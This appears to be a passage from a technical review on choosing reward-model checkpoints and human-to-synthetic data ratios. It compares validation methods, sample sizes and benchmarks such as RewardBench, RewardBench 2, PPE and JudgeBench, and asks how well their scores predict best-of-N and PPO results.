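| Safety pairs | Whether training on chat and reasoning has harmed judgements about dangerous requests | Changes in most other skills |
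| Coding pairs | Whether the judge can apply what it has learned to another topic | Whether it can find bugs |

Meta's coding pairs are a weak test of bug-finding because the rejected answer responds to a different request and may contain no bugs. RewardBench's code items instead contrast a correct solution with a faulty one. Training a judge on Meta's coding pairs raised its score in RewardBench's Reasoning category by only 1.2 points.

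The coding and reasoning sets were also built that way. A checkpoint that gets better at noticing answers to the wrong question will probably improve on both sets, even if it is no better at comparing two answers to the right one. The coding set is therefore less independent than "out-of-distribution" suggests. If the safety pairs are from HH-RLHF, like those in Meta's comparison of prompt types, their human labels provide a check on the synthetic recipe, though only for one topic.

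A smaller problem is that the HelpSteer2 validation labels may not match the training labels. Wang and colleagues used a weighted sum of the five ratings that penalises verbosity for training, but they describe the better answer in validation as the one with "higher summed scores". If that means a plain sum, some labels will be reversed. For example, two answers might both get 3 for helpfulness, 3 for correctness, 4 for coherence and 1 for complexity, while one gets 1 for verbosity and the other gets 3. The wordier answer would win on the plain sum, 14 to 12, but lose on the weighted sum, 5.5 to 6.3. Selection on such labels would favour checkpoints that had learned less from the penalty on verbosity.

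In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues chose checkpoints using a combination of accuracy and position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. This makes sense for a judge, because average accuracy can hide position bias. A judge that is right 70% of the time in either order has the same average accuracy as one that is right 60% of the time in one order and 80% in the other, but the second can't be right in both orders on more than 60% of pairs. A scoring model doesn't need this check because it scores each answer separately.

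They don't give the formula for that combination or explain how they combined the four sets for the mixtures. With equal weights, HelpSteer2 would have a quarter of the influence, and pairs made with the synthetic recipe would have half.

### When the validation sets disagree

The weights given to human and synthetic validation scores can determine which checkpoint is chosen. Suppose checkpoint A scores 72% on human validation pairs and 92% on synthetic ones, while checkpoint B scores 70% and 96%. Weighting the two scores equally favors B, 83% to 82%, while using only the human pairs favors A.

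If the human set has weight w, A's lead is

2w − 4(1 − w) = 6w − 4

so A wins only if the human set gets more than two-thirds of the weight. A developer who simply pools the validation pairs lets the size of each set decide. With 530 human pairs and 2,000 synthetic ones, the human weight is 21% and B wins easily.

An equal average also assumes that a point on one set is worth as much as a point on the other. But human validation labels contain a lot of scattered error. If a random fraction e of the labels is wrong and the checkpoint's true accuracy is a, then

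measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

If a quarter of the human labels are wrong, A's measured 72% corresponds to a true accuracy of 94%, and B's 70% to 90%. The true gap is 4 points, as large as B's lead on the synthetic set. Random errors shrink the measured gap between checkpoints but don't change their order on average. A consistent error in synthetic labels can reverse the order, because a checkpoint that has learned the labelling model's bias scores higher on those labels.

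However, A's lead on 530 human pairs is only about 11 pairs. Suppose the checkpoints disagree on 53 of the pairs, with A right on 32 and B right on 21. Two equally good checkpoints would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six. B's lead on 2,000 synthetic pairs is 80 pairs, which is too large to be chance. The human result is therefore less certain than the synthetic one, even though accuracy on human pairs matters and accuracy on synthetic pairs may not.

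The choice should depend on the reward model's intended use. For predicting ordinary users' preferences, A is probably the better choice, though labelling more human pairs would be better than relying on a lead of 11. B is the better choice if the reward model will mostly judge maths and the synthetic labels come from checks more reliable than people, such as known solutions.

### Training on machine labels and choosing on human ones

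*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a method that would pick A. In the first stage of its pipeline, the developers train reward models on "silver" pairs, labelled by language models, and keep the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on "gold" pairs, verified by people. They repeated this stage eight times and collected roughly a million pairs in total.

The advantage of the gold pairs is that a checkpoint doesn't score higher on them by learning a quirk of the labelling models, unless the annotators share that quirk. They might share some, since they could consult language models as well as search engines. But the rules made annotators responsible for the final verdict and barred them from leaving it entirely to a language model.

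Skywork's experiments suggest that this care was worthwhile. Human curation of the data raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 3.2 points when they followed the full procedure, with tools and written guidance for each pair. These figures are for training data, but careless labels would also make a validation set less useful.

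Skywork also used the gold pairs to decide what the next reward model would train on, so they are not an independent test. For each gold pair the current model got wrong, the pipeline retrieved up to eight similar pairs from an unverified pool. For a pair the model got right with probability p, the number was 8(1 − p), rounded up, which gives four pairs at a probability of 0.6 and one at 0.9. Language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, using similar gold pairs as examples.

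The next training set therefore resembled the parts of the gold set where the model was weak. Accuracy would probably rise faster on gold pairs than on new human-labelled pairs. It would have been cleaner to choose checkpoints on the developers' separate human-labelled set, which they used only as a sanity check after each round.

A bad choice of checkpoint could also affect later data. In the second stage, the pipeline used the chosen reward model to screen tens of millions of further pairs and kept the existing label wherever the model's estimated probability that it was correct was above 50%. If the checkpoint had a bias towards long answers, for example, wrong labels that favoured long answers would often have passed.

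Keeping human pairs for validation is a sensible precaution, but the evidence for it is indirect. Skywork's ablations compare ways of curating and annotating data, so they don't show how much worse the reward model would have been if the developers had chosen checkpoints using held-out silver pairs.

### How many validation pairs are enough?

Driss and colleagues used the same 100 examples, kept separate from the target and test sets, to choose a checkpoint for nearly every method they compared. An accuracy near 70% measured on 100 examples has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the 95% margin of error is about 9 points either way.

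Comparing two checkpoints from the same run is easier than that figure suggests, because they rank most pairs the same way. If exactly one of them is right on a share q of the n pairs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about √(q/n). The table assumes q is 10%, and its last column gives the chance of picking the better checkpoint when it is truly 2 points more accurate.

| Validation pairs | Standard error of a 70% accuracy | Standard error of the difference | Chance of picking the better checkpoint |
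|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 74% |
| 530 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 98% |
| 5,000 | 0.6 | 0.4 | over 99% |

Luck affects the choice more when there are more checkpoints to choose from. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each pair differs on 10% of the validation examples, the highest score on 100 examples will be about 3.4 points too high on average. On 530 examples, it will be about 1.5 points too high. With learned weights, Driss and colleagues sometimes had as many as 100 saved models to choose from, ten from each of ten passes. They measured the chosen model on separate test pairs, so this luck doesn't inflate their reported results, but it could still have led them to choose a worse checkpoint.

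Driss and colleagues chose the checkpoint by loss instead of accuracy. Loss takes into account how confident the model is about each pair, but a few pairs can dominate it. If the model scores the wrong answer 5 points higher, that pair has a Bradley-Terry loss of 5.0 and adds 0.05 to the average over 100 pairs. That is about half of the 0.106 improvement that learned weights produced on the STEM test, so one mislabelled pair could change which checkpoint looks best. They call their protocol simple and leave to future work alternatives such as cross-validation, which would rotate the examples used for validation.

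Judges are another source of noise, because the same judge can give different verdicts when it samples its reasoning again. Wang and colleagues averaged their HelpSteer2 results over both answer orders and three random seeds. This takes 3,180 written judgements for 530 pairs, and a developer would have to repeat them for every checkpoint. Averaging makes each verdict more reliable, but it can't compensate for having too few pairs.

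### Does choosing beat keeping the last checkpoint?

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) report the most careful test of small validation sets in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned language models to answer maths and commonsense questions, and saved 10 to 31 checkpoints in each original run. The best and worst checkpoints in a typical run differed by 3.5 points, so choosing well could improve the result.

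They then varied the number of validation examples while keeping the checkpoints and test questions the same. The table shows the effect on test accuracy, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Comparison | Maths, 60 runs | Commonsense, 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Using the full validation set instead of 32 examples | +0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | +0.87 (0.55 to 1.32) |
| Choosing by accuracy instead of validation loss | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +1.05 (0.47 to 1.39) |
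| Choosing by accuracy instead of keeping the last checkpoint | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) | +0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) |

The full sets had 305 to 313 maths examples and 1,024 commonsense questions. More examples led to better choices, but even the full sets gave no clear advantage, on average, over keeping the last checkpoint. Choosing by validation loss did worse than keeping the last checkpoint, by an average of 0.70 points on maths and 0.96 on commonsense. Choosing by accuracy beat the last checkpoint in 9 of the 19 maths set-ups and lost to it in the other 10.

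A second experiment by Chang and colleagues shows the problem with selecting and testing a checkpoint on the same examples. They split each test set in half, chose the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half, and measured its lead over the last checkpoint on both halves. The lead was 1.33 points on the half used for selection and 0.05 on the other, so almost all of the apparent gain was luck. The two halves came from the same distribution, so a mismatch between validation and test questions can't explain the difference.

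These results may not carry over to reward models trained on mixtures. Chang and colleagues trained on one kind of data at a time, for a fairly short period, and their questions had definite answers. If repeated human pairs cause serious memorisation, the last checkpoint could be much worse than an earlier one. Still, a developer should always report the last checkpoint's score, since without it nobody can tell whether selecting a checkpoint helped.

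### Loss or accuracy?

Validation loss is convenient because the training program already calculates it, but the checkpoint with the lowest loss is often not the most accurate. In *Instruct-SkillMix*, Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models to follow instructions and found that validation loss did not identify their best checkpoint, so they chose by performance on 100 held-out questions.

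*Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) compared the two criteria on 26 tabular datasets and two image collections. It measured how far the chosen checkpoint's test accuracy fell short of the best reached at any point in the run, as a percentage of that best accuracy. The table gives the 95th percentile of this shortfall for models trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification.

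| Data and protocol | Chosen by validation loss | Chosen by validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Images, after the full run | 18.3% | 1.8% |
| Tabular data, after the full run | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| Images, with early stopping | 18.3% | 3.0% |
| Tabular data, with early stopping | 17.1% | 19.8% |

Early stopping ended a run after 20 passes without improvement. This made accuracy the worse criterion on the tabular data, perhaps because accuracy can stay flat and then rise again, so training stops too soon. The difference between criteria matters less if a developer finishes the run and then compares all the checkpoints. Apicella and colleagues found no criterion that was always best, and they tested no language models. Their tabular runs lasted up to 20,000 passes, while reward models usually train for one to three.

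The best way to choose a reward model checkpoint probably depends on the model's design. For a judge like Meta's, validation loss would measure how well the model predicts the exact words of a sample judgement. Accuracy is a more direct measure because many other judgements could reach the same verdict, and the results on maths and instruction-following are a reasonable guide here. For a scoring model, the Bradley-Terry loss depends on the probability of the right verdict, which is much closer to what the developer wants. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the scores, not just their order, which is another reason to look at loss. A developer could choose by accuracy and use loss to reject checkpoints that make very confident mistakes.

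### Training for more than one pass

Many developers train reward models for only one pass over the data to avoid memorisation, which limits the number of checkpoints to choose from. Malik and colleagues questioned this practice after training 120 reward models for one, two or three passes, with different learning rates, base models and training data. The best reward model had trained for two passes in eight of the 18 combinations of base model and data they list. Reward models trained for more than one pass also did not necessarily do worse when they used them to train language models.

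This is evidence against a strict one-pass rule, but it doesn't establish that two passes are better. Malik and colleagues picked the 18 winners from runs with different settings and random seeds by their scores on RewardBench 2, so some probably scored highest by chance.

When batches draw equally from each source, the model passes through the smaller source more often, so a developer should record the number of passes through each source for every checkpoint. A run that ends after one pass also differs from a checkpoint taken halfway through a two-pass run, because most training schedules lower the learning rate towards the end. Meta's schedule lowered it to a fifth of its peak.

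### Choosing for a distribution outside the training data

Validation pairs drawn from the training sources can't show how well a reward model will do on data unlike either source. Lin and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on the test set of its own dataset was a poor predictor of its accuracy on other data, and the same could be true of checkpoints from one run.

The criterion for choosing a checkpoint can also matter. Chang and colleagues cite *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (Ruan and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that choosing by accuracy and choosing by perplexity, a measure based on loss, can involve different trade-offs between performance inside and outside the training distribution.

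A small sample from the target distribution can be more useful than a large sample from elsewhere. Suppose checkpoint A is truly 2 points better than checkpoint B on the target distribution, but B is 4 points better on synthetic pairs. A developer who compared them on 100 target pairs would pick A 74% of the time, as the earlier table shows. With 5,000 synthetic pairs, the developer would almost never pick A, and adding more would make the wrong choice more certain. If the checkpoints ranked in the same order on synthetic pairs as on the target, the larger set would be the better guide. A developer can test this by checking whether both sets give the same order for checkpoints that differ widely, such as the first and last.

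If there is no money for target labels, unlabelled prompts may help. Chang and colleagues also tested a rule that needs no correct answers. They found the most common answer to each question among the checkpoints, then kept the checkpoint that gave these answers most often. On maths, this rule beat selection by validation loss by 0.85 points, although its 0.15-point lead over the last checkpoint could be chance. For reward models, the rule could use the checkpoints' verdicts instead of answers. But it is a poor safeguard against a shared bias, because if most of the checkpoints had learned to favour long answers from the synthetic labels, the majority verdict would favour them too.

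Synthetic validation sets often contain several versions of the same prompt, so all versions of a prompt should go into either training or validation. Chang and colleagues split their data this way so that the model could not do well by remembering a near-copy. Their 305 validation examples for one of the maths benchmarks came from 244 original questions. When they kept one version of each question, the benefit of a larger validation set fell from 0.32 to 0.22 points.

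### A procedure

The strongest evidence here is against testing on the examples that chose the checkpoint. The preference for human validation pairs rests more on reasoning than on direct comparisons. A developer who wants to compare mixture ratios could proceed as follows:

1. Describe the target distribution and collect validation pairs from it. At Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30 per human pair, 1,000 pairs would cost $1,300. Keep all versions of a prompt on the same side of the split.
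2. Write down the selection rule before training, including what to do about near-ties. For example, find the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the target pairs, and if the last checkpoint is within one standard error of it, keep the last one.
3. Apply the same rule to every ratio, including human data alone and synthetic data alone. Otherwise, a difference between ratios may come from the way the checkpoints were chosen.
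4. Report the accuracy on each validation set separately, with the number of pairs, for both the chosen checkpoint and the last one. Readers with a different target can then apply their own weights.
5. Train each ratio with several random seeds and compare the averages. Three runs per ratio would turn a seven-way comparison into 21 runs, so it may be better to test fewer ratios.
6. Choose the ratio on validation data as well, and run the test benchmark only after that. Meta kept RewardBench out of its choice of checkpoints, but a developer who adopts 5:1 because it tied for the top score in Meta's sweep is using RewardBench to choose the ratio, and needs a different test to find out how good the resulting reward model is.

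## Why might the best ratio on one benchmark fail on another?

Benchmarks differ in how much weight each skill gets, how the wrong answers are produced and what counts as a right answer, so a mixture of human and synthetic data that does well on one can do badly on another. Malik and colleagues trained otherwise similar reward models on each of two datasets and on both combined. One dataset gave the highest score on RewardBench, the combination did best on RewardBench 2, and the other dataset did best on a test of 16,038 human votes.

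### Different weights, different winners

RewardBench weights its four categories equally in the overall score. In Meta's ratio sweep, the category scores of the 1:2 and 5:1 mixtures both add up to 343.1, so the two tie overall, and most changes in the weights will break the tie. The table applies other weights to the category scores that Wang and colleagues published.

| Weights | Human data alone (0:1) | 1:2 | 5:1 | Winner |
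|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four categories equal | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 1:2 and 5:1 tie |
| Chat Hard counts twice | 82.5 | 82.8 | 83.1 | 5:1 |
| Safety counts twice | 86.2 | 86.4 | 86.2 | 1:2 |
| Reasoning counts twice | 85.8 | 85.8 | 85.7 | 0:1, by 0.06 |
| Categories weighted by number of pairs | 85.9 | 85.7 | 85.5 | 0:1 |
| Reasoning half, Chat and Safety a quarter each | 89.8 | 89.4 | 89.0 | 0:1 |
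| Chat, Safety and Reasoning equal, no Chat Hard | 90.8 | 90.7 | 90.2 | 0:1 |

The second-to-last row imitates RM-Bench, a 2024 benchmark. According to *CDRRM* (2026), RM-Bench has separate categories for chat, safety, maths and code. If those four count equally, maths and code make up half the score instead of a quarter. *CDRRM* also swaps the sizes of RewardBench's Safety and Reasoning categories. This error would change the result if the categories were weighted by number of pairs, making 1:2 the best ratio.

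Without Chat Hard, the 5:1 mixture falls from joint first to fourth, with 1:5 among the mixtures ahead of it. No weighting of the categories can put 1:1 or 2:1 first, because the 1:2 mixture equals them on Chat and beats them in the other three categories.

Most of these leads are a few tenths of a point, far smaller than RewardBench's sampling error, so a developer shouldn't choose a ratio from any one row. The original average isn't a good basis for choosing either, because 5:1's lead there depends on Chat Hard.

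### Test items built like the training pairs

The 5:1 mixture may do well on Chat Hard partly because some of its items resemble Meta's synthetic pairs. Many Chat Hard items come from LLMBar, a test of whether a judge notices when an answer doesn't follow the instruction. In about half of Chat Hard, the rejected answer responds to an altered version of the user's instruction, as in Meta's pairs.

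RewardBench 2 has a category of such items, called Focus, with 495 of its 1,865 prompts. Malik and colleagues followed LLMBar's method, in which a language model slightly alters a user's prompt and the answers to the altered versions become the rejected ones. In one example, the user asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The three rejected answers instead discuss the bomb's effect on international relations, its environmental damage and changes in American public opinion.

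Like Meta, Malik and colleagues took user prompts from the WildChat project, but their prompts had not been released before. They checked the method by hand but did not check every Focus item that way.

A reward model trained on more of Meta's synthetic pairs should therefore do relatively well on Focus and on half of Chat Hard. But it may not be any better at finding a factual error in an answer that stays on topic. This is an inference, because Meta's paper came out before RewardBench 2 and the seven judges have no Focus scores.

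Meta's results from repeated training fit this explanation. After three rounds, the judge trained on synthetic pairs led the one trained on HelpSteer2 by half a point overall, but trailed it 90.3 to 91.3 with Chat Hard excluded. But the resemblance alone doesn't guarantee a gain, because Meta's coding pairs lowered accuracy on Chat Hard.

Other benchmarks resemble other kinds of training data. One of them, PPE, has two parts, which Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) describe in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*. The table, based largely on *Skywork-Reward-V2* and *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), shows how developers made the main benchmarks.

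| Benchmark | Test items | What decides which answer is better |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs from 23 existing sources | Mostly how the developers built the pair, with manual checks |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts, most with one good answer and three bad ones | A different method in each category, such as altered prompts or checking programs |
| PPE Preference | 16,038 pairs from Arena | Users' votes |
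| PPE Correctness | 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each | Known answers and automatic tests |
| RMB | Answers to 49 kinds of task | GPT-4's ratings, with human checks |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts with three good and three bad answers | Small errors in the bad answers, with the style varied separately |
| JudgeBench | 620 pairs | Correctness on hard knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding questions |

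PPE Preference resembles human data from Arena, while RMB resembles data labelled by GPT-4. The original RewardBench also favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences, according to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026). A developer who raised the share of GPT-4 labels could gain on RMB and RewardBench but lose on PPE Preference, even if the new labels were no better or worse than the ones they replaced.

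Benchmark scores can also depend on which models wrote the answers. Malik and colleagues used reward models to rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. The reward models ranked answers from the model family they were built on slightly higher. Training on preference data that contained answers from Tulu, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, also made them rank Tulu's answers higher. Synthetic pairs can therefore make a reward model rank one model's answers higher, which helps on a benchmark only if that model wrote many of the good answers.

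A crude rule can also score reasonably well on one benchmark and fail on another. Frick and colleagues included a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which, judging by its name, prefers the longer answer. On difficult Arena prompts, it agreed with users 59.8% of the time and beat five trained reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters. On PPE Correctness, it scored 46%, worse than guessing. A mixture that teaches a reward model a strong length bias could therefore seem harmless when tested against human votes but do badly on tests of correctness.

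### How well do the benchmarks agree?

*Skywork-Reward-V2* compares 31 open reward models on RewardBench and several newer benchmarks. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on the newer benchmarks sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed about the same. For example, QRM-Gemma-2-27B scores 94.4 on RewardBench and Starling-RM-34B scores 80.8, but Starling leads by 10.5 points on PPE Preference and 18.6 on RMB.

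Part of the reason may be a lack of variety among the top-scoring models. Sixteen of the top 20 models on RewardBench use the same base model, directly or indirectly, or have very similar training data. Many of the gains on RewardBench may therefore come from one approach that happens to suit it.

The paper gives individual benchmark results for 24 earlier models that output a score. The table shows the correlation between their results on each benchmark and their results on RewardBench. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means no straight-line relationship.

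| Benchmark | Correlation with RewardBench |
|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.87 |
| PPE Correctness | 0.49 |
| JudgeBench | 0.42 |
| RM-Bench | 0.39 |
| RMB | 0.05 |
| PPE Preference | −0.03 |

With only 24 models, the margin of error on a correlation near zero is about 0.4 either way, so RewardBench and human votes could still be modestly related, but not closely related.

A single model can have a large effect on the correlation between two benchmarks. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, quotes from Skywork's paper a correlation of 0.03 between PPE Preference and RewardBench 2. The correlation across the 24 published models is almost the same, at 0.04. Leaving out QRM-Gemma-2-27B, which scores unusually badly on PPE Preference, raises it to about 0.3.

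Malik and colleagues found much closer agreement, with correlations between five benchmarks ranging from 0.89 to 0.98 across 17 of their own reward models. They had deliberately trained three of the 17 on reversed labels, and those three scored badly on almost every benchmark. Without them, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and PPE Preference falls from 0.89 to 0.46, while the correlation between RewardBench 2 and the original RewardBench falls only from 0.97 to 0.91. The lower figures are more relevant to a ratio sweep, because a developer is usually choosing between reward models that all work reasonably well.

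Two reward models can also tie on one benchmark and differ greatly on others. EvalPlanner, Meta's judge trained without human preference labels, and NVIDIA's scoring model trained on HelpSteer2 both score 93.9 on RewardBench in Skywork's comparison. Both developers started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. NVIDIA's model leads by 65.8 to 50.9 on JudgeBench, while EvalPlanner leads by 80.0 to 72.2 on RM-Bench. Someone who compared the human and synthetic recipes on RewardBench alone would think they were equally good, though the models' different designs may explain some of the gaps on the other benchmarks.

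### When only the training data changes

Published reward models differ in data, design and base model, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Four reward models from Malik and colleagues allow a cleaner comparison because all were built on Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open chat model, and trained for one pass at the same learning rate. Their training data came from two datasets. The Tulu mix has 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and the Skywork dataset has 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets, including some with human labels.

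| Training data | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, first run | 78.8 | 60.0 | 66.9 | 63.5 | 60.8 |
| Tulu, second run | 78.7 | 58.9 | 67.3 | 63.4 | 58.8 |
| Skywork | 87.1 | 65.8 | 66.1 | 61.0 | 59.5 |
| Both | 85.9 | 68.0 | 68.4 | 62.9 | 60.8 |

Skywork's data beats Tulu's by more than 8 points on RewardBench but loses by about 2.5 on PPE Preference. PPE Preference has so many pairs that the 2.5-point gap is more than four standard errors. This result is surprising because Tulu's data, labelled entirely by GPT-4o, produced better agreement with human voters than Skywork's, which included human labels. The differences on PPE Correctness mean less, because the two Tulu runs differ by 2 points there.

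One category can decide which dataset looks better. In Malik and colleagues' best runs for each combination of data and base model, Skywork's data gives a higher overall score on RewardBench 2 than Tulu's for all five base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With Tulu 3 8B SFT, for example, switching from Tulu's data to Skywork's raises Focus from 71.3 to 93.7 but lowers Factuality from 74.3 to 62.9. Without Focus, Tulu's data has the higher average for three of the five base models. Skywork's advantage on Focus may come partly from the shortcuts in length and formatting that *UNMASK* found in that category.

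A small correction to a dataset can also have uneven effects. The first version of Skywork's dataset overlapped with RewardBench, and the developers removed the overlapping examples in the second. Their 8-billion-parameter reward model then rose from 92.5 to 93.1 on RewardBench but fell from 71.8 to 64.7 on RM-Bench. RM-Bench reuses RewardBench's prompts, so the removed examples may have raised the earlier RM-Bench score. But the 27-billion-parameter model lost only 0.9 points on RM-Bench after the same correction and gained 3.3 on PPE Preference. These comparisons isolate the effect of the correction only if Skywork changed nothing else in the training.

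In *Crowd Comparative Reasoning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of synthetic data by training smaller judge models on either 10,000 or 30,000 judgements written by GPT-4o. Each judgement compared a pair of answers from the Tulu mix. In a second version, GPT-4o first compared both answers with several others, which helped it identify more details.

| Judge | Kind of judgement | RewardBench, 10,000 to 30,000 | JudgeBench, 10,000 to 30,000 |
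|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | 66.8 to 72.5 | 60.1 to 50.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With extra comparisons | 69.7 to 70.0 | 66.4 to 50.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Ordinary | 68.1 to 71.4 | 50.2 to 48.2 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | With extra comparisons | 68.8 to 73.3 | 49.8 to 50.1 |

More synthetic data raised every score on RewardBench and three other benchmarks in the experiment. But on JudgeBench, both Llama judges fell to about the level of guessing. A developer using RewardBench would choose 30,000 judgements for the Llama judge, while one using JudgeBench would choose 10,000.

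The two drops on JudgeBench are too large to be sampling error, but the Qwen results hardly changed, and each score appears to come from a single training run. This is too little evidence to conclude that more synthetic data generally harms performance on JudgeBench.

Combining both kinds of judgement had the opposite effect. A Qwen judge trained on all 60,000 examples scored 61.6 on JudgeBench, at least 11 points more than with either set of 30,000 alone. On RewardBench, the gain over the better single set was only 0.8 points. Both sets were synthetic, so this isn't evidence about the human share, but it does show that mixing can help a lot on one benchmark and very little on another.

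A reward model's lead on a benchmark sometimes depends on the format of the questions. The knowledge questions in JudgeBench tell the model to finish by repeating the letter of its answer five times. Zhilin Wang, HelpSteer2's lead author, removed this instruction and the repeated letters, a change that shouldn't affect which answer is correct. The score of Skywork's reward model trained on 26 million pairs fell from 74.7 to 70.1. A version trained on the same pairs plus others with labels the developers had reversed fell from 80.5 to 66.9, losing its lead.

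The larger mixture had led by 5.8 points and now trailed by 3.2. With only 154 questions, 3.2 points is a difference of five questions, so we can't be sure the smaller mixture is better. Zhilin Wang sees the larger fall as a sign of overfitting to JudgeBench's format. After initially filtering their data, Skywork's developers searched it for overlaps with the benchmarks and found no further contamination, so the cause isn't clear.

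### From a benchmark score to a better language model

Most developers want a reward model so they can improve a language model. Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 scores predict success in two uses, best-of-N selection and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. PPO is a form of reinforcement learning that changes the language model itself.

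In the best-of-N experiment, Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 answers to each question from tests of maths, coding, knowledge and instruction-following. Each of 113 reward models selected one answer per question. The average performance of the selected answers correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2.

The PPO results, by contrast, varied little with the reward model's RewardBench 2 score. Malik and colleagues took a language model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests and trained it with each of nine reasonably good reward models that came from the same model family and had suitable training prompts. The reward models scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2, but the trained language models all scored between 59.5 and 60.7 on the nine tests. Training with the reward model that scored 49.8 gave a language model score of 60.2, slightly higher than the 59.8 from the reward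 model that scored 68.5. A ratio could therefore add many points on RewardBench 2 without improving the results of PPO.

Higher RewardBench 2 scores even went with worse PPO results when the reward model came from a different line of models than the language model being trained. The highest-scoring reward model in this experiment, at 72.6, was built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It was the best of the 17 at choosing among 16 answers, but PPO with it raised the Tulu language model's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. Tulu and Llama Instruct share a base model and differ in their later training, so the mismatch doesn't have to be large to hurt PPO results. Weakening the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point didn't close the gap.

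Training data mattered in a similar way. These are the results for the four reward models that differed only in their data:

| Training data | RewardBench | Best of 16 answers | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, first run | 78.8 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu, second run | 78.7 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Skywork | 87.1 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Both | 85.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |

Skywork's data had the highest RewardBench score but gave the worst results in both best-of-N selection and PPO. The best-of-N gap is convincing because the two Tulu runs differ by only 0.6 points, but the PPO gap is less certain because those runs differ by 0.8. Malik and colleagues attribute the poor PPO results to a mismatch between the prompts in Skywork's data and those used in PPO training. If that's right, the best mixture depends partly on the prompts a developer plans to use later.

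Frick and colleagues used human votes to measure the usefulness of nine reward models. Each reward model chose preferred and rejected answers to 8,000 prompts, and the researchers used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each one's choices. Arena's users then cast 12,190 votes between the resulting models. Four of the nine trained copies scored slightly below the original Llama model.

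Skywork's paper gives RewardBench scores for six of the reward models, and among these six the correlation between RewardBench score and final Arena score is −0.84. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score, 93.8, led to an Arena score of 1173, while the one with the lowest, 87.6, led to 1204. Six models are too few to establish that RewardBench is misleading in general. The 31-point Arena gap is also modest, since the model with the higher Arena score would win only about 54% of votes against the other.

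Accuracy on PPE Preference predicted the Arena scores better than accuracy on PPE Correctness did, which is unsurprising because PPE Preference and the final test both consist of votes by Arena users. A reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories also predicted those scores better than its average accuracy did. Frick and colleagues suggest this is because a language model can exploit any weakness in the reward model during training. A ratio that produces slightly lower average accuracy but no bad category might therefore be safer.

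A more recent experiment, in *R-Align* (2026), compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had similar scores on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 and PPE Preference. In reinforcement learning, rewards rose steadily with both judges, but with RRM-32B the language model's actual performance collapsed on general questions, science, coding and instruction-following. The experiment covers only one pair of judges, but their benchmark scores did not predict this difference.

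### What benchmark scores are still good for

Benchmarks are still useful for rejecting bad reward models, and a ratio whose reward model scores very low isn't worth testing further. Malik and colleagues trained three reward models on reversed labels, which scored 41.4, 22.1 and 6.1 on RewardBench 2. The language models trained with them reached only 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0.

RewardBench 2 scores have a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-N results across reward models of very different quality, which is strong evidence that the benchmark measures something useful. But among the 14 reward models with normal labels in the PPO experiment, the correlation is about 0.65, so the benchmark accounts for roughly 40% of the variation in best-of-N results. That is enough to make a large lead meaningful, but not a lead of one or two points.

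Category scores can be more informative than the average. RewardBench 2's maths category was a particularly good guide to choosing answers in maths and coding. Factuality had the strongest overall relationship with best-of-N results, and Focus had a weaker one. Malik and colleagues point out that their practical tests didn't measure the skill Focus covers, so the category may still be valuable. But a developer whose synthetic pairs mostly improve a reward model's Focus score has less reason to expect better answers in maths or coding.

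The benchmarks have changed since Meta's sweep. In March 2026, *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* described scores on the original RewardBench as close to saturation, which leaves little room to distinguish good mixtures. *IF-RewardBench* reported the same month that LLMBar and RewardBench 2 were also approaching saturation. *Diffusion Reward Models*, published in September, uses RewardBench 2, both parts of PPE, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but not the original RewardBench.

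Some newer benchmark papers test whether their scores predict practical results. *IF-RewardBench* ranks 15 judges by how well they choose among eight answers to new user prompts, and its scores match this ranking better than scores from older instruction-following benchmarks do. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow one person's preferences, and compares the scores with results from best-of-N and PPO. It uses a language model with only half a billion parameters, so the relationship may differ for larger models.

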